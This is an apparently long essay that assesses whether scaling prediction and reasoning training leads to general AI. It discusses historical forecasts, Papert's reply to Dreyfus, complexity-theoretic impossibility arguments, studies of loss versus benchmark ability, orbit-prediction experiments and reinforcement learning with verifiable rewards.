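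Simon correctly predicted that a computer would beat the chess champion, but it took four times as long as he expected. His broader claim was less accurate, because Deep Blue could beat Kasparov but do almost nothing else. Even if all four forecasts had come true on time, machines might still have been unable to handle most human problems. Simon nevertheless went further in 1960, predicting that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

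### One continuum or several

The first of four fallacies Mitchell identifies in thinking about AI is the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum. When a machine does something amazing in one area, people tend to assume that the field has moved closer to general AI. She points out that journalists and companies called Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and GPT-3 steps toward general AI. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a report on a workshop where Mitchell spoke, describes the underlying assumption as that a chess computer's kind of intelligence is continuous with a person's.

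Deep Blue's methods led to better chess programs, and Watson never became the general medical adviser that IBM had advertised, but larger models of GPT-3's kind became chatbots that people use for a wide range of work. All three systems were called steps towards general AI, and the charge of fallacy applied equally to all three, so neither the label nor the charge helped to tell them apart.

Intelligence may lie on a continuum, from simple animals through children to educated adults, and evolution did produce the higher levels from the lower ones, so there is a path from simple to general intelligence. But this does not show that a particular chess program is on that path, or that improving its chess would move it further along.

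Mitchell also warns that test scores can be a poor measure of progress, because a system may learn a shortcut, meaning a statistical pattern that gives the right answers for the wrong reasons. By 2021 machines had outscored people on tests with names like "reading comprehension", although they were still far from matching human reading in general. A rising score can therefore reflect better shortcuts, which may not help with new problems.

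### Papert's reply

The best-known early answer to Dreyfus came from Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher at MIT. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, separates three claims that he thinks Dreyfus conflates: that computers have some limit in principle, that AI research had stagnated, and that programs were already close to that limit. Papert argues that knowing a limit exists doesn't help researchers unless somebody can say where it is. When Dreyfus tried to locate the limit, he relied on his impression that research had stagnated.

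Papert thought this impression was out of date. Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess, but in 1967 a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT beat Dreyfus. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the state of the field, not predicting its future. Papert replied that if Dreyfus dismissed the program because it was not a world champion, he had no quarrel with researchers who wanted only ordinary human competence. If Dreyfus instead accepted it as a significant advance, his way of locating the limit had already failed once.

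He also thought Dreyfus had misread how engineering matures. Aviation pioneers built whole aeroplanes and flew them, while later engineers worked on specialised problems and could not have built an aeroplane alone. An outsider who looked only for finished machines would mistake this specialisation for a lack of progress.

Papert's most important objection was about quantity. Dreyfus had placed checkers among the activities that digital computers could manage and chess among those that required an entirely different sort of machine. Papert thought the two games differed only in degree. A player has about 7 legal moves at each turn in checkers and about 30 in chess. Looking six moves ahead means considering 7⁶, or about 118,000, sequences in checkers and 30⁶, or 729 million, in chess. A computer about 6,000 times faster than one that searched checkers to this depth could therefore search chess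 to the same depth in the same time. Papert complained that Dreyfus judged all digital computers by the small machines of the first decade, and that Dreyfus's theory allowed for "no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'".

This is an early version of the case for scaling, and for chess it proved right. Deep Blue was a digital computer that succeeded in large part because it was enormously fast. But chess programs improved without becoming more general, so the example supports the improvement premise but not transfer. Papert also stressed that he was attacking Dreyfus's arguments, not his conclusions. His memo removes some reasons to expect AI to fail, but does not show that AI will succeed.

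### What a fallacy charge can show

The first-step critics' case is similarly limited, because a weak argument can still have a true conclusion. Bar-Hillel argued that high-quality automatic translation was impossible, partly because a program could not work out that the pen in "the box was in the pen" must be a playpen, since a box does not fit in a writing pen. Current language models handle such sentences easily. Mitchell's paper opens by citing confident predictions that self-driving cars would be widespread by 2020. None came true on time, but driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities.

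Machine translation is also a warning for the optimists. It became good when programs that learned from large collections of text replaced hand-made dictionaries and grammars. The early researchers correctly expected machines to translate well, but they were wrong to think their own method would achieve it. The scaling argument is about whether a particular method will succeed, so success by another method would not support it.

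Defenders of scaling have better evidence than Simon had, because they have a measured trend instead of a single success. Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss fell along a smooth curve, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Each larger model tested the trend, because its loss could have departed from the curve.

Laplace's rule gives a rough idea of how strongly a long record of success predicts further success. After n successes and no failures, it gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) that the next m attempts will all succeed. We can treat each tenfold increase in scale as an attempt that succeeds if the trend holds.

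| Successes so far | Trend holds for the next increase | Trend holds for the next seven |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 67% | 22% |
| 7 | 89% | 53% |

The longer record of seven successes makes the next increase fairly likely to succeed, but the chance that the next seven all succeed is still close to even. The rule also treats all increases as alike, which a critic could deny. A monkey that had climbed seven trees, each taller than the last, would be wrong to conclude that it could eventually climb to the moon. Each increase also costs more than the last. If cost grows in proportion to scale, seven more increases would multiply it by ten million.

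Even a reliable curve predicts only loss, and nobody knows how low the loss would have to be for general intelligence, or whether any loss would be low enough. The charge of first-step thinking is therefore reasonable against someone who uses the curve to predict the arrival of general intelligence without further evidence, but unfair to someone who uses it to predict the next model's loss.

### A proof that the road is closed

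*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that no feasible amount of computation could produce human-like intelligence by learning from data. If the proof is correct, the improvement premise is false for every method of learning, including those not yet invented.

Their argument uses computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, n. A method that takes n³ steps qualifies, but one that takes 2ⁿ steps soon becomes impractical as n grows, as does an exhaustive search for a proof as the proof gets longer.

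Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation, written as a string of up to n bits, with something a person did in it. For each situation s, some set of behaviours Bₛ counts as human-like, out of a larger set B of possible behaviours. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than K bits, that satisfies

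Pr[A(s) is in Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε

The left side is the program's chance of responding in a human-like way to a random situation. The fraction on the right is the chance of doing so by guessing. Ingenia only has to succeed with probability δ. Both δ and ε can be tiny, as long as they shrink no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

This is a very low standard. Suppose 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like in every situation, so guessing succeeds 1% of the time. With n = 100 and ε = 1/n², the program has to succeed 1.01% of the time. With δ = 1/n, Ingenia may fail to find such a program in 99 of 100 attempts. Her data contain no errors, she may use any method, and she knows that a suitable program exists. The program may run quickly, because the difficulty is supposed to lie in finding it.

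The proof connects this task to an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces strings of n bits, each labeled 0 or 1. We know that either a fast program of at most k bits predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to find out which. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this is NP-hard. A fast solution would therefore give fast solutions to a huge family of problems for which no one has found any in decades, and nearly all computer scientists believe that no such solution exists.

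Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction.

1. Suppose some fast learning method solves Ingenia's task.
2. Give it the labelled strings from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the program it returns on new strings.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
5. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that the labels are predictable. Otherwise, answer that they are not.

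If the labels are predictable, each attempt has a chance of at least δ of producing a program that beats guessing. With δ = 1/100, the chance that 500 attempts all fail is less than 1%. If the labels are unpredictable, no program of the permitted length can clearly beat guessing, and enough testing will show that none of the programs produced does. The fast learner would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is supposed to be impossible, so no such learner can exist.

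Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that current AI systems are "decoys" that must go wrong in exponentially many situations, however human they seem in casual tests. They also rule out building a mind one ability at a time, because if engineers could quickly model each ability and quickly combine the models, they would have a fast method for the whole task.

### Whose behaviour the learner has to learn

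In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) locates the error in the move from step 1 to step 2. Ingenia's method only had to learn from human behaviour, but step 2 gives it labels from an arbitrary source. The method might do well on the human data and fail on the labelled strings, which would not contradict Hirahara's result.

The proof works only if the method has to learn from every source that a fast program can imitate. According to Guerzhoy, the appendix to the original paper assumes this, since it describes a mechanism that learns "regardless of the distribution". But under that assumption, the theorem shows only that some rules are easy to follow and hard to learn from examples. Computer scientists have known that since the 1980s, and it is not specific to human behaviour.

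Guerzhoy supports the objection by applying the proof to another task. The proof does not describe how people behave, so we could replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection of images. The same steps would prove that no machine can feasibly learn to label those photographs, although neural networks learned to do so in 2012. The same steps would also prove that no machine can feasibly learn to sort pictures into dark and light ones, which is a trivial task.

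Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players make legal moves, and people seldom write random strings of letters. A learning method with a suitable inductive bias can exploit such structure, as networks designed for images exploit regularities in photographs. A problem that is hard in general can also have easy cases. For example, determining whether a list of logical clauses can all be true together is NP-hard in general, but easy if no clause has more than two alternatives. To show that human-like behaviour is infeasible to learn, someone would have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

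Van Rooij and colleagues could reply with their point that people with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation, so human behaviour might include arbitrary rules after all. Guerzhoy doubts that this kind of repair would work. The rule may be easy to learn if the data include the person's working. If the data leave out the working or a secret key, the task may be impossible, but not in an interesting way. For example, neither a machine nor another person can predict messages encrypted with a key they have never seen.

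The same distinction applies to Yudkowsky's example of a web page that lists products of large primes before their factors. Predicting that page perfectly may well be infeasible. But people can't factor such numbers either, so a machine could be as intelligent as a person and still fail to predict the page. Intractability is therefore a stronger objection to the ideal of perfect prediction than to general intelligence in the human range.

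Existing systems also seem to pass a test similar to Ingenia's. If we count the next token of a text as a behaviour, guessing evenly among GPT-3's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 15.6 bits per token, while GPT-3's loss was about 2.5 bits. This doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns how the work grows as situations get more complicated, and predicting text is only one kind of behaviour. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI systems can't meet even the theorem's low standard.

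Van Rooij and Guest's later article, *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, restates the result as established and does not address Guerzhoy's objection. Unless someone repairs the proof, it does not affect the case for the improvement premise. No theorem shows the opposite, that human behaviour is feasible to learn, and Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable.

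### The best program for a given machine

The ideals of perfect prediction and perfect reasoning ignore the cost of computation, and many of the difficulties with approximating them come from this. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian worked out a different ideal, called bounded optimality. They start with a particular machine M, a class of environments E and a measure of success U. The bounded-optimal program is

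l* = argmax(l) V(l, M, E, U)

where l ranges over the programs that M can run, and V is the average success that a program achieves when it runs on M in those environments. Time spent computing counts against a program whenever the world does not wait for it.

Suppose a machine sorts letters that arrive once a second, and any letter not sorted within a second is lost. Program A reads an address in half a second and is right 90% of the time. Program B takes one and a half seconds and is right 99% of the time. Program C is never wrong but takes an hour. If these are the only programs available, A is optimal, since B and C would sort nothing. On a machine twice as fast, B takes 0.75 seconds and becomes optimal. C has the most accurate method, but it would give no useful result if it were stopped after a second.

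Unlike Solomonoff's predictor, this ideal is always attainable by the machine. A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them is the best. Closeness to the ideal is also clearly defined as a small difference in V. A program can be close without resembling a perfect reasoner or predictor, which avoids the mistake that Lipsey and Lancaster warned about. The class E has to be stated explicitly, whereas a similar choice is implicit in the universal machine of Solomonoff's predictor.

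Exact optimality is a fragile standard, because a trivial change that saves one step can make another program the best. Russell and Subramanian therefore also defined a looser standard. A program meets it if, for some fixed number k, the program running on a machine k times faster does at least as well as any program on the original machine, once the environments are complex enough. The looser standard makes it easier to build good programs out of parts.

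For example, suppose we can write a good program for any deadline known in advance, but we don't know the actual deadline. We can run the program for a deadline of 1 second, then the ones for 2, 4, 8 and so on, and keep the latest answer. If the machine is interrupted just before 15 seconds, its latest answer comes from the 4-second run, which used a little over a quarter of the time available. A machine four times faster makes up for this loss, whatever the deadline is.

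The new ideal does not guarantee that a system meeting it would be generally intelligent. Perfect prediction seemed sufficient for general intelligence because it set no limit on what the system could work out. The best program for a pocket calculator is not generally intelligent, and the best program for a data centre might not be either. Whether it is depends on the machine and the environments, and nobody knows how to specify a class of environments that represents most human cognitive tasks.

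The definition also does not explain how to find the best program. A machine with one gigabyte of memory can hold about 2^(8,000,000,000) different programs, far too many to test. Training is one way to search among them, but the definition does not show that training ends near the best one. Gopher was not the best, because the smaller Chinchilla scored higher after training with the same amount of computation. Such a comparison can show that a program is not the best, but not how far it falls short, and failing to find a better program would not show that none exists.

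Scaling also changes the target, because a larger machine has a different best program. A larger model may outperform a smaller one and still fall further short of the best its own hardware could do. Its developers might then gain more by changing the training method than by buying more hardware.

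## Whether better prediction has brought broader ability

According to the pretraining argument, a language model's other abilities will grow as its predictions improve. People already have those abilities, so one test is to compare how well people and models predict text. If general intelligence comes with good prediction, a model that predicts as well as a person should be roughly as capable.

### People and models at the same game

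Claude Shannon used a guessing game in 1951 to estimate the entropy of English. A person guessed each character of a passage until they got it right, and Shannon recorded only the number of guesses. Those numbers encode the whole passage, because an identical twin who made the same guesses could turn them back into text. But Shannon couldn't tell from them how confident the person was. Someone whose first guess is "e" may think it 95% likely or 30% likely, so he could give only a range for the entropy, from 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character.

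In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues had 60 people play a similar game with tokens from web pages. The players made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same text, and a model more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3 beat every player. Practice hardly helped, since seven people who spent about five hours making over 500 guesses each still scored between 26% and 32%. Part of the gap may come from the players' unfamiliarity with tokens, since it shrank considerably when the team counted only tokens that were whole words.

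First guesses don't measure log loss, and nobody can state probabilities for 50,000 tokens. So in a second experiment, 54 people saw two candidates at a time, the real next token and one from a small version of GPT-2, and said how likely each was to be the real one. From these answers, Shlegeris and colleagues estimated that people had a higher loss than the small GPT-2. This result is less secure than the first, because people are bad at giving calibrated probabilities and log loss penalizes overconfidence. An earlier estimate put people ahead of GPT-3, at about 3.6 bits per word against 4.4, but it came from fitting a curve to the scores of much weaker models and extrapolating far beyond them.

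Compression offers another comparison, because a better predictor makes smaller files. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang and colleagues (2023) used Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text, to compress images and audio. It reduced patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG, designed for images, reduced the patches to 58.5%, and FLAC, designed for audio, reduced the speech to 30.3%. Skill at predicting text had carried over to pictures and sound, but this was transfer from one prediction task to another, and a program can compress a photograph of a dog without being able to recognize the dog. The percentages also exclude the model itself, whose 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

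Language models were better than people at next-token prediction while still worse at writing coherent text. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, including rare names and unusual phrases. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models that predict well could still be poor at planning.

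A model can predict text much better than a person on average even if it can barely follow an argument. Suppose that 95 of every 100 tokens depend on familiar phrasing and the other five on following an argument. The model's prediction loss, where lower is better, is 2 bits on each token of the first kind and 4 bits on each of the second, while the person's is 3 bits and 1 bit. The model's average loss is then 2.1 bits per token, compared with 2.9 for the person.

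Defenders of scaling can reply that human performance was never the target. Evolution did not select people for predicting tokens, and the ideal predictor's loss is the irreducible entropy, not the human score. This is a good reply, but it removes the argument's most natural milestone, human-level loss, which in gwern's account of the stages of training was the point at which a model would have to understand everything. Without it, the argument doesn't imply any particular loss at which general ability should arrive, and the only way to find out how ability changes with loss is to measure both.

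### Test scores against loss

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, measured both prediction and ability in 31 public models with 1.3 to 72 billion parameters. They tested ability with 12 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in three areas: knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics. To test prediction, they collected about 100 million characters of related text for each area, from web pages, GitHub code and mathematics papers. The text was recent, so the models were unlikely to have seen it in training. They measured loss in bits per character to compare fairly between models that divide text into tokens differently.

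The average benchmark score rose in nearly a straight line as the loss fell. The correlation was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect line, and a model's score typically differed from the line by about three percentage points. Within each area the correlation was about −0.95. The pattern held across models from different organisations, with different designs and training data.

This is good evidence that loss and ability are correlated, though Huang and colleagues went too far in calling the relation "a universal principle". A developer with more money can train a larger model on more and better text, which would improve both loss and test scores even if neither caused the other. Test scores can also mislead. Three Qwen models did better in mathematics than their loss predicted, and their training data had apparently included some of the test questions, so the team left them out of the fit.

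The correlation also depended on the text being predicted. It was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with loss on ordinary web pages, or knowledge scores with loss on code. The close relation was between predicting code and writing code, or between predicting mathematics papers and solving mathematics problems. This is still evidence for the transfer premise, because continuing other people's code is a different task from writing a program that works. But it does not show that getting better at predicting text in general brings ability in every field.

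Even within one field, the relation between prediction and ability may be less simple. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) criticizes earlier work for treating code as a kind of natural language, even though code has strict syntax and builds abstractions from explicit parts such as functions and classes.

The comparison across organisations does not show whether loss matters by itself or only reflects model size. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) addressed this by training more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, with the same design and on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They saved copies of the three main models throughout training and tested these copies on 12 sets of questions in the two languages.

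Models with the same loss got the same scores, even when one was small and had trained for a long time and the other was large and had trained briefly. Published results for Meta's LLaMA models mostly followed the same pattern. So at least when the training text stays the same, loss is a better guide to ability than size is.

The tests fell into two groups, however. On eight of them, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, every model did no better than chance until its loss fell to about 2.2 nats per token, and scores began to climb only after that. The table shows three tests from each group.

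| Test | What it asks | Scores while loss is above 2.2 | Correlation with loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | Improving | −0.994 |
| HellaSwag | Which event is likely to come next | Improving | −0.994 |
| RACE | Questions about a given article | Improving | −0.963 |
| MMLU | School, college and professional exam questions | At chance | −0.903 |
| GSM8K | Mathematical word problems | At chance | −0.874 |
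| GSM8K in Chinese | The same problems, translated | At chance | −0.829 |

The first group improves gradually, while the second improves only past a threshold. Du and colleagues think this is because the tasks differ in difficulty. For example, RACE and MMLU both consist of multiple-choice exam questions, but RACE supplies the article that contains the answer.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) had already called such abilities emergent, meaning that larger models have them and smaller ones do not, so nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the effect might come from the scoring. A model that gets steadily better at each step of a problem will appear to improve suddenly if it earns a mark only when every step is right, because it can get most steps right and still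 rarely earn the mark. Du and colleagues checked this for the two sets of exam questions by measuring the probability that models gave to the correct option, which can show gradual progress, and found the same threshold. The criticism is stronger for word problems, which need several correct steps in a row.

These results answer part of nost's doubt that ability would grow quickly enough as loss falls, because exam scores rose substantially with reductions in loss that developers could afford. But the thresholds also justify some of nost's caution. Du and colleagues trained 28 of their smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each, and all of them stayed near chance on the four harder tests. Anyone who had seen only those models could not have told when, or whether, the scores would rise. Huang and colleagues found a straight-line relation partly because they studied only well-trained models,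 and they warn that the relation may not hold for a model that has not yet acquired the ability being tested.

The figure of 2.2 applies only to that text and that way of dividing it into tokens. No one has a comparable figure for abilities that models still lack. Beren, a blogger who writes about training models, also expects the link between predicting the web and solving hard problems to weaken as models improve. A weak model gets better at mathematics from almost any web text, because some of it is mathematical. Once a model is strong, it has already learned the common patterns, so predicting ordinary pages better helps it very little with new mathematics, though probably still some. Beren presents this as an impression from practice, not a measured result, but it fits the weak correlation found when the text and the test did not match. It also explains why a proven scaling law for loss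 on one body of text doesn't cover everything people now call scaling.

### Orbits without gravity

Benchmark scores can't show what a model has learned in order to predict. Ilya Sutskever argued that predicting well enough requires understanding the reality behind the data. In astronomy, accurate prediction came before the explanation. Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation, which also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses don't cover. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that had learned to predict planets' positions had also learned Newton's law.

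They simulated ten million solar systems and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. A Transformer with 109 million parameters then learned to predict each next position, just as a language model learns to predict the next token. On solar systems it had never seen, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a predictor that assumed each planet would stay where it was, and about 1,000 times smaller when both predicted 100 steps ahead.

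By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained the model a little further to give the force at each point of an orbit. They supplied the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system and asked for the rest. If the model had been using something like Newton's law to predict positions, a few examples should have been enough. Its answers were poor.

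The team then repeated the exercise with the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated solar systems, using a program to search for the formula that best fit the model's answers. Five samples of those answers gave five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The model seemed to predict positions using a collection of local tricks rather than a single law.

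A control experiment showed that the test could be passed. Vafa and colleagues gave a very simple predictor the true masses, positions and velocities. It estimated each force from the two most similar cases it had seen, and the same search recovered Newton's law from its estimates in all five samples. The examples therefore contained enough information for a predictor that already represented the world in the right terms, but the control does not show that anyone could have worked out those terms from the orbits.

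A light planet and a slightly heavier one follow the same path around a sun, so no predictor could learn a planet's mass from its path. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by revealing two values of the force on each test orbit, which fixes the masses' contribution and leaves only the effect of distance to work out. They also trained another model on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both bodies visibly move. In the formula they recovered from that model, the force falls off exponentially with distance rather than with the square of the distance.

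Defenders of scaling can also object that the model did not need Newton's law to predict the orbits. The simulated planets did not pull on one another, so ellipses were enough, and most astronomers of the 17th century did not find the law either. A model trained on many kinds of physical data might do better, because one law could then replace many separate tricks. This is a reasonable defence of training on broad data, but anyone who makes it accepts that a model can predict one task almost perfectly and still learn nothing that applies to the next.

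Vafa and colleagues gave a smaller version of the task to three large language models, whose training data describes Newton's law many times. OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each received 450 positions of a planet, ten of them paired with a number, and had to fill in the missing numbers. The researchers did not tell the models that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor, but the test covered only five solar systems, and a model could fail to recognise an unnamed force even if it had learned the law.

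The same paper contains results from the board game Othello that favour transfer. Models trained only to predict the next move from a list of earlier moves chose legal moves more than 99% of the time. Vafa and colleagues then trained them to answer new questions about the board, which the models had never seen, and compared them with networks with no earlier training. The table gives the Transformers' accuracy.

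| Question about the board | No earlier training | Trained first to predict moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Are there more black tiles or more white ones? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does black have more tiles in the top half or the bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Does black have more tiles along the edge? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Learning to predict moves clearly helped with other kinds of questions. But when the team asked a model to draw the whole board, it often got some tiles wrong in ways that didn't change which moves were legal. The model had learned a great deal about the board, but only as much as predicting moves required.

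*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) argues for a similar view on philosophical grounds. Even a program that makes .zip files responds to some structure in what it compresses, so asking whether compression involves understanding is too crude. A better question is which structure a system has captured and what that lets it predict. The Othello system would have captured the features of the board that decide which moves are legal, and the orbit system would have captured the shapes of the paths but not the force that produces them.

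### Separating prediction from later training

Today's chatbots are poor evidence about prediction alone, because developers train them further after pretraining. Much of that training rewards models for solving problems with a chain of thought, which is reasoning the model writes out before its answer. One rough way to reduce the effect of this training is to make a model answer without a chain of thought.

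In January 2023 the researcher Leo Gao suggested that future models would still struggle to combine facts without a chain of thought. To make this precise, he asked on a forecasting site whether, by 2026, a language model would be able to add the atomic number of uranium (92) to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died (76). A model probably knows both facts, but it has to recall and add them without writing anything down. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both released in late 2025, gave the correct answer, 168, in 128 of 128 attempts.

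Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has also measured how hard a mathematics problem models can solve without writing out their reasoning. Its *Measuring no-CoT math time horizon* rates difficulty by how long a problem takes a person and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length has grown exponentially for Anthropic's leading models. The problems are easy, though, and many take a person between one and five minutes. The result also depends on the prompt. GPT-4 lies on the same trend as the later Anthropic models if the prompt repeats the problem several times, which gives the model more to process without letting it write, but not if the prompt states the problem only once.

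More seems to be happening inside these models than the sceptics expected, but they can still solve only a limited range of problems without writing out their reasoning. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought*, examined models' internal activity for signs that they had worked out a solution before writing it. They found that models mostly plan a short way ahead and proceed step by step, and that written reasoning remains critical for problems with many steps.

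Making models answer immediately doesn't fully isolate the effect of pretraining either. Later training changes a model's parameters, and some of the effects may remain even when the model can't write anything before answering. A cleaner test would compare models straight after pretraining, as Huang and colleagues did, but the newest models they tested date from early 2024.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, used about ten times as much computation in pretraining as GPT-4, and many people found it disappointing. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow checked whether it had improved less than expected from earlier models, using the eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months in 2024. These models have between 1 and 405 billion parameters and differ mainly in scale, so they show roughly how much benchmark scores rise with computation.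 By that standard, GPT-4.5 was on the trend or slightly above it.

OpenAI nevertheless used less computation to pretrain GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. Until then, each GPT model had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* from the news site Transformer. The article quotes Josh You, an analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, published in September 2025, attributes the reduction to OpenAI's decision to focus on scaling the training that follows pretraining. Its comparison covers only the final training run. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more computation than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's spending on computation for research was growing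 from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

This suggests that a tenfold increase in pretraining produced roughly the gain that the trend implied, and that OpenAI could get a larger gain by spending the same money elsewhere. It doesn't show that better prediction had stopped bringing ability. Epoch AI expected the company to return to larger runs once it had worked out how to use more computation in later training, though it would then be scaling more than next-token prediction.

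### Whether the claim could turn out false

Evidence can support the transfer premise only if some evidence could count against it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, argue that the usual version fails this requirement. They distinguish a weak scaling hypothesis, that loss on new text falls along a particular kind of curve as computation increases, from a strong one, that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. The weak hypothesis is a proper scientific claim because it would be false if the curve flattened out, but few people would care about loss if it were unrelated to ability. The strong hypothesis does not specify which abilities will appear or when, so no result can contradict it. If a larger model lacks an ability, the ability may still appear in the next one.

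They contrast this with the study of human development. Psychologists also say that abilities such as language emerge from simpler processes, but they already know which abilities children acquire, and rival theories of how this happens make different predictions. With language models, researchers often notice an ability first and then call it emergent. Wei and colleagues made unpredictability part of their definition of an emergent ability.

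Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also doubt that existing tests measure models' intelligence. People who do well on one kind of reasoning test tend to do well on others, so psychologists think the tests reflect a common ability. Journalists have reported IQ scores of 150 for GPT-4 and 100 for Claude 3, but the models' answers did not show the pattern of correlations found in people, so the scores may be meaningless. The same concern applies to any average of benchmark scores that researchers treat as a measure of intelligence, including the one Huang and colleagues used.

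The objection is right about the open-ended claim that "abilities will emerge," but several of the results above come from testing narrower claims that could have failed. If benchmark scores follow a straight line against loss, a new model's loss should predict its score to within a few points. If loss matters and size does not, two models with the same loss and the same training text must do equally well, and a single clear exception would refute the claim. Tmychow's comparison could have shown GPT-4.5 far below the trend. These tests are also more interesting than a curve of loss alone.

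The thresholds are harder to predict. Du and colleagues located one by training models that crossed it, and we can now use it to make a firm prediction: another model with the same design and training text should do no better than chance on MMLU if its loss is 2.3, and better than chance if its loss is 2.1. But their work gives no way to calculate in advance where the next threshold lies, and they conclude that nobody can predict all of a model's abilities by extrapolating from models with higher loss. On this point their results support Rushing and Gomez-Lavin.

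The strong hypothesis rests on the explanation that models have to build simulations of the processes that produced their data in order to compress it. The orbit experiment shows that researchers can test this explanation in particular cases and that it can fail. Whether a failure counts against scaling depends on what scaling's defenders are willing to commit to. If they answer every failure by calling for a larger model or broader data, the explanation becomes as hard to refute as the hypothesis.

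Critics of scaling can be vague too, and Gao's forecast about uranium and Euler shows how to avoid this. Gao named a task, ruled out written reasoning and set a date, and the result went against the sceptical view. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin similarly recommend that all researchers register their predictions and measures before they train or test a model.

To make the transfer premise testable, its proponents would have to specify a list of tasks, an amount of computation and a date. The claim that some larger predictor will eventually be generally intelligent can never be refuted, because a still larger one is always possible. It would be true even if reaching general intelligence took the hundred successive tenfold increases in resources that nost imagined.

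## Whether training in narrow reasoning has spread to other tasks

The newer version of the argument from perfect reasoning relies on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers now add after pretraining. Like the early theorem provers, a model trained this way works on problems with definite answers, but it also learns from its successes which steps are worth trying.

Some people who build these systems hope that skill in narrow reasoning will spread to other tasks. In a Scientific American interview, Alex Wei and Sheryl Hsu, who worked on an OpenAI model for the International Mathematical Olympiad, discussed how a system that writes complex proofs could help lead to AGI. That would require skill at proofs to carry over to work that involves no proofs.

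### Rewarding correct answers

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) formally describes the four steps that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards repeats.

1. The model receives a problem and writes several attempts, each with a chain of thought and a final answer.
2. A program checks each attempt and gives it a reward r, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
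3. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct attempts more probable and the incorrect ones less probable.
4. The adjusted model goes on to new problems.

Training aims to maximise the average of r over problems and attempts, which is the model's expected share of correct answers. In GRPO, one common method, the size of the adjustment depends on how an attempt's reward compares with the average for all attempts at the same problem. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt is 0.75 above the average and each incorrect one is 0.25 below it. If all eight are wrong, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

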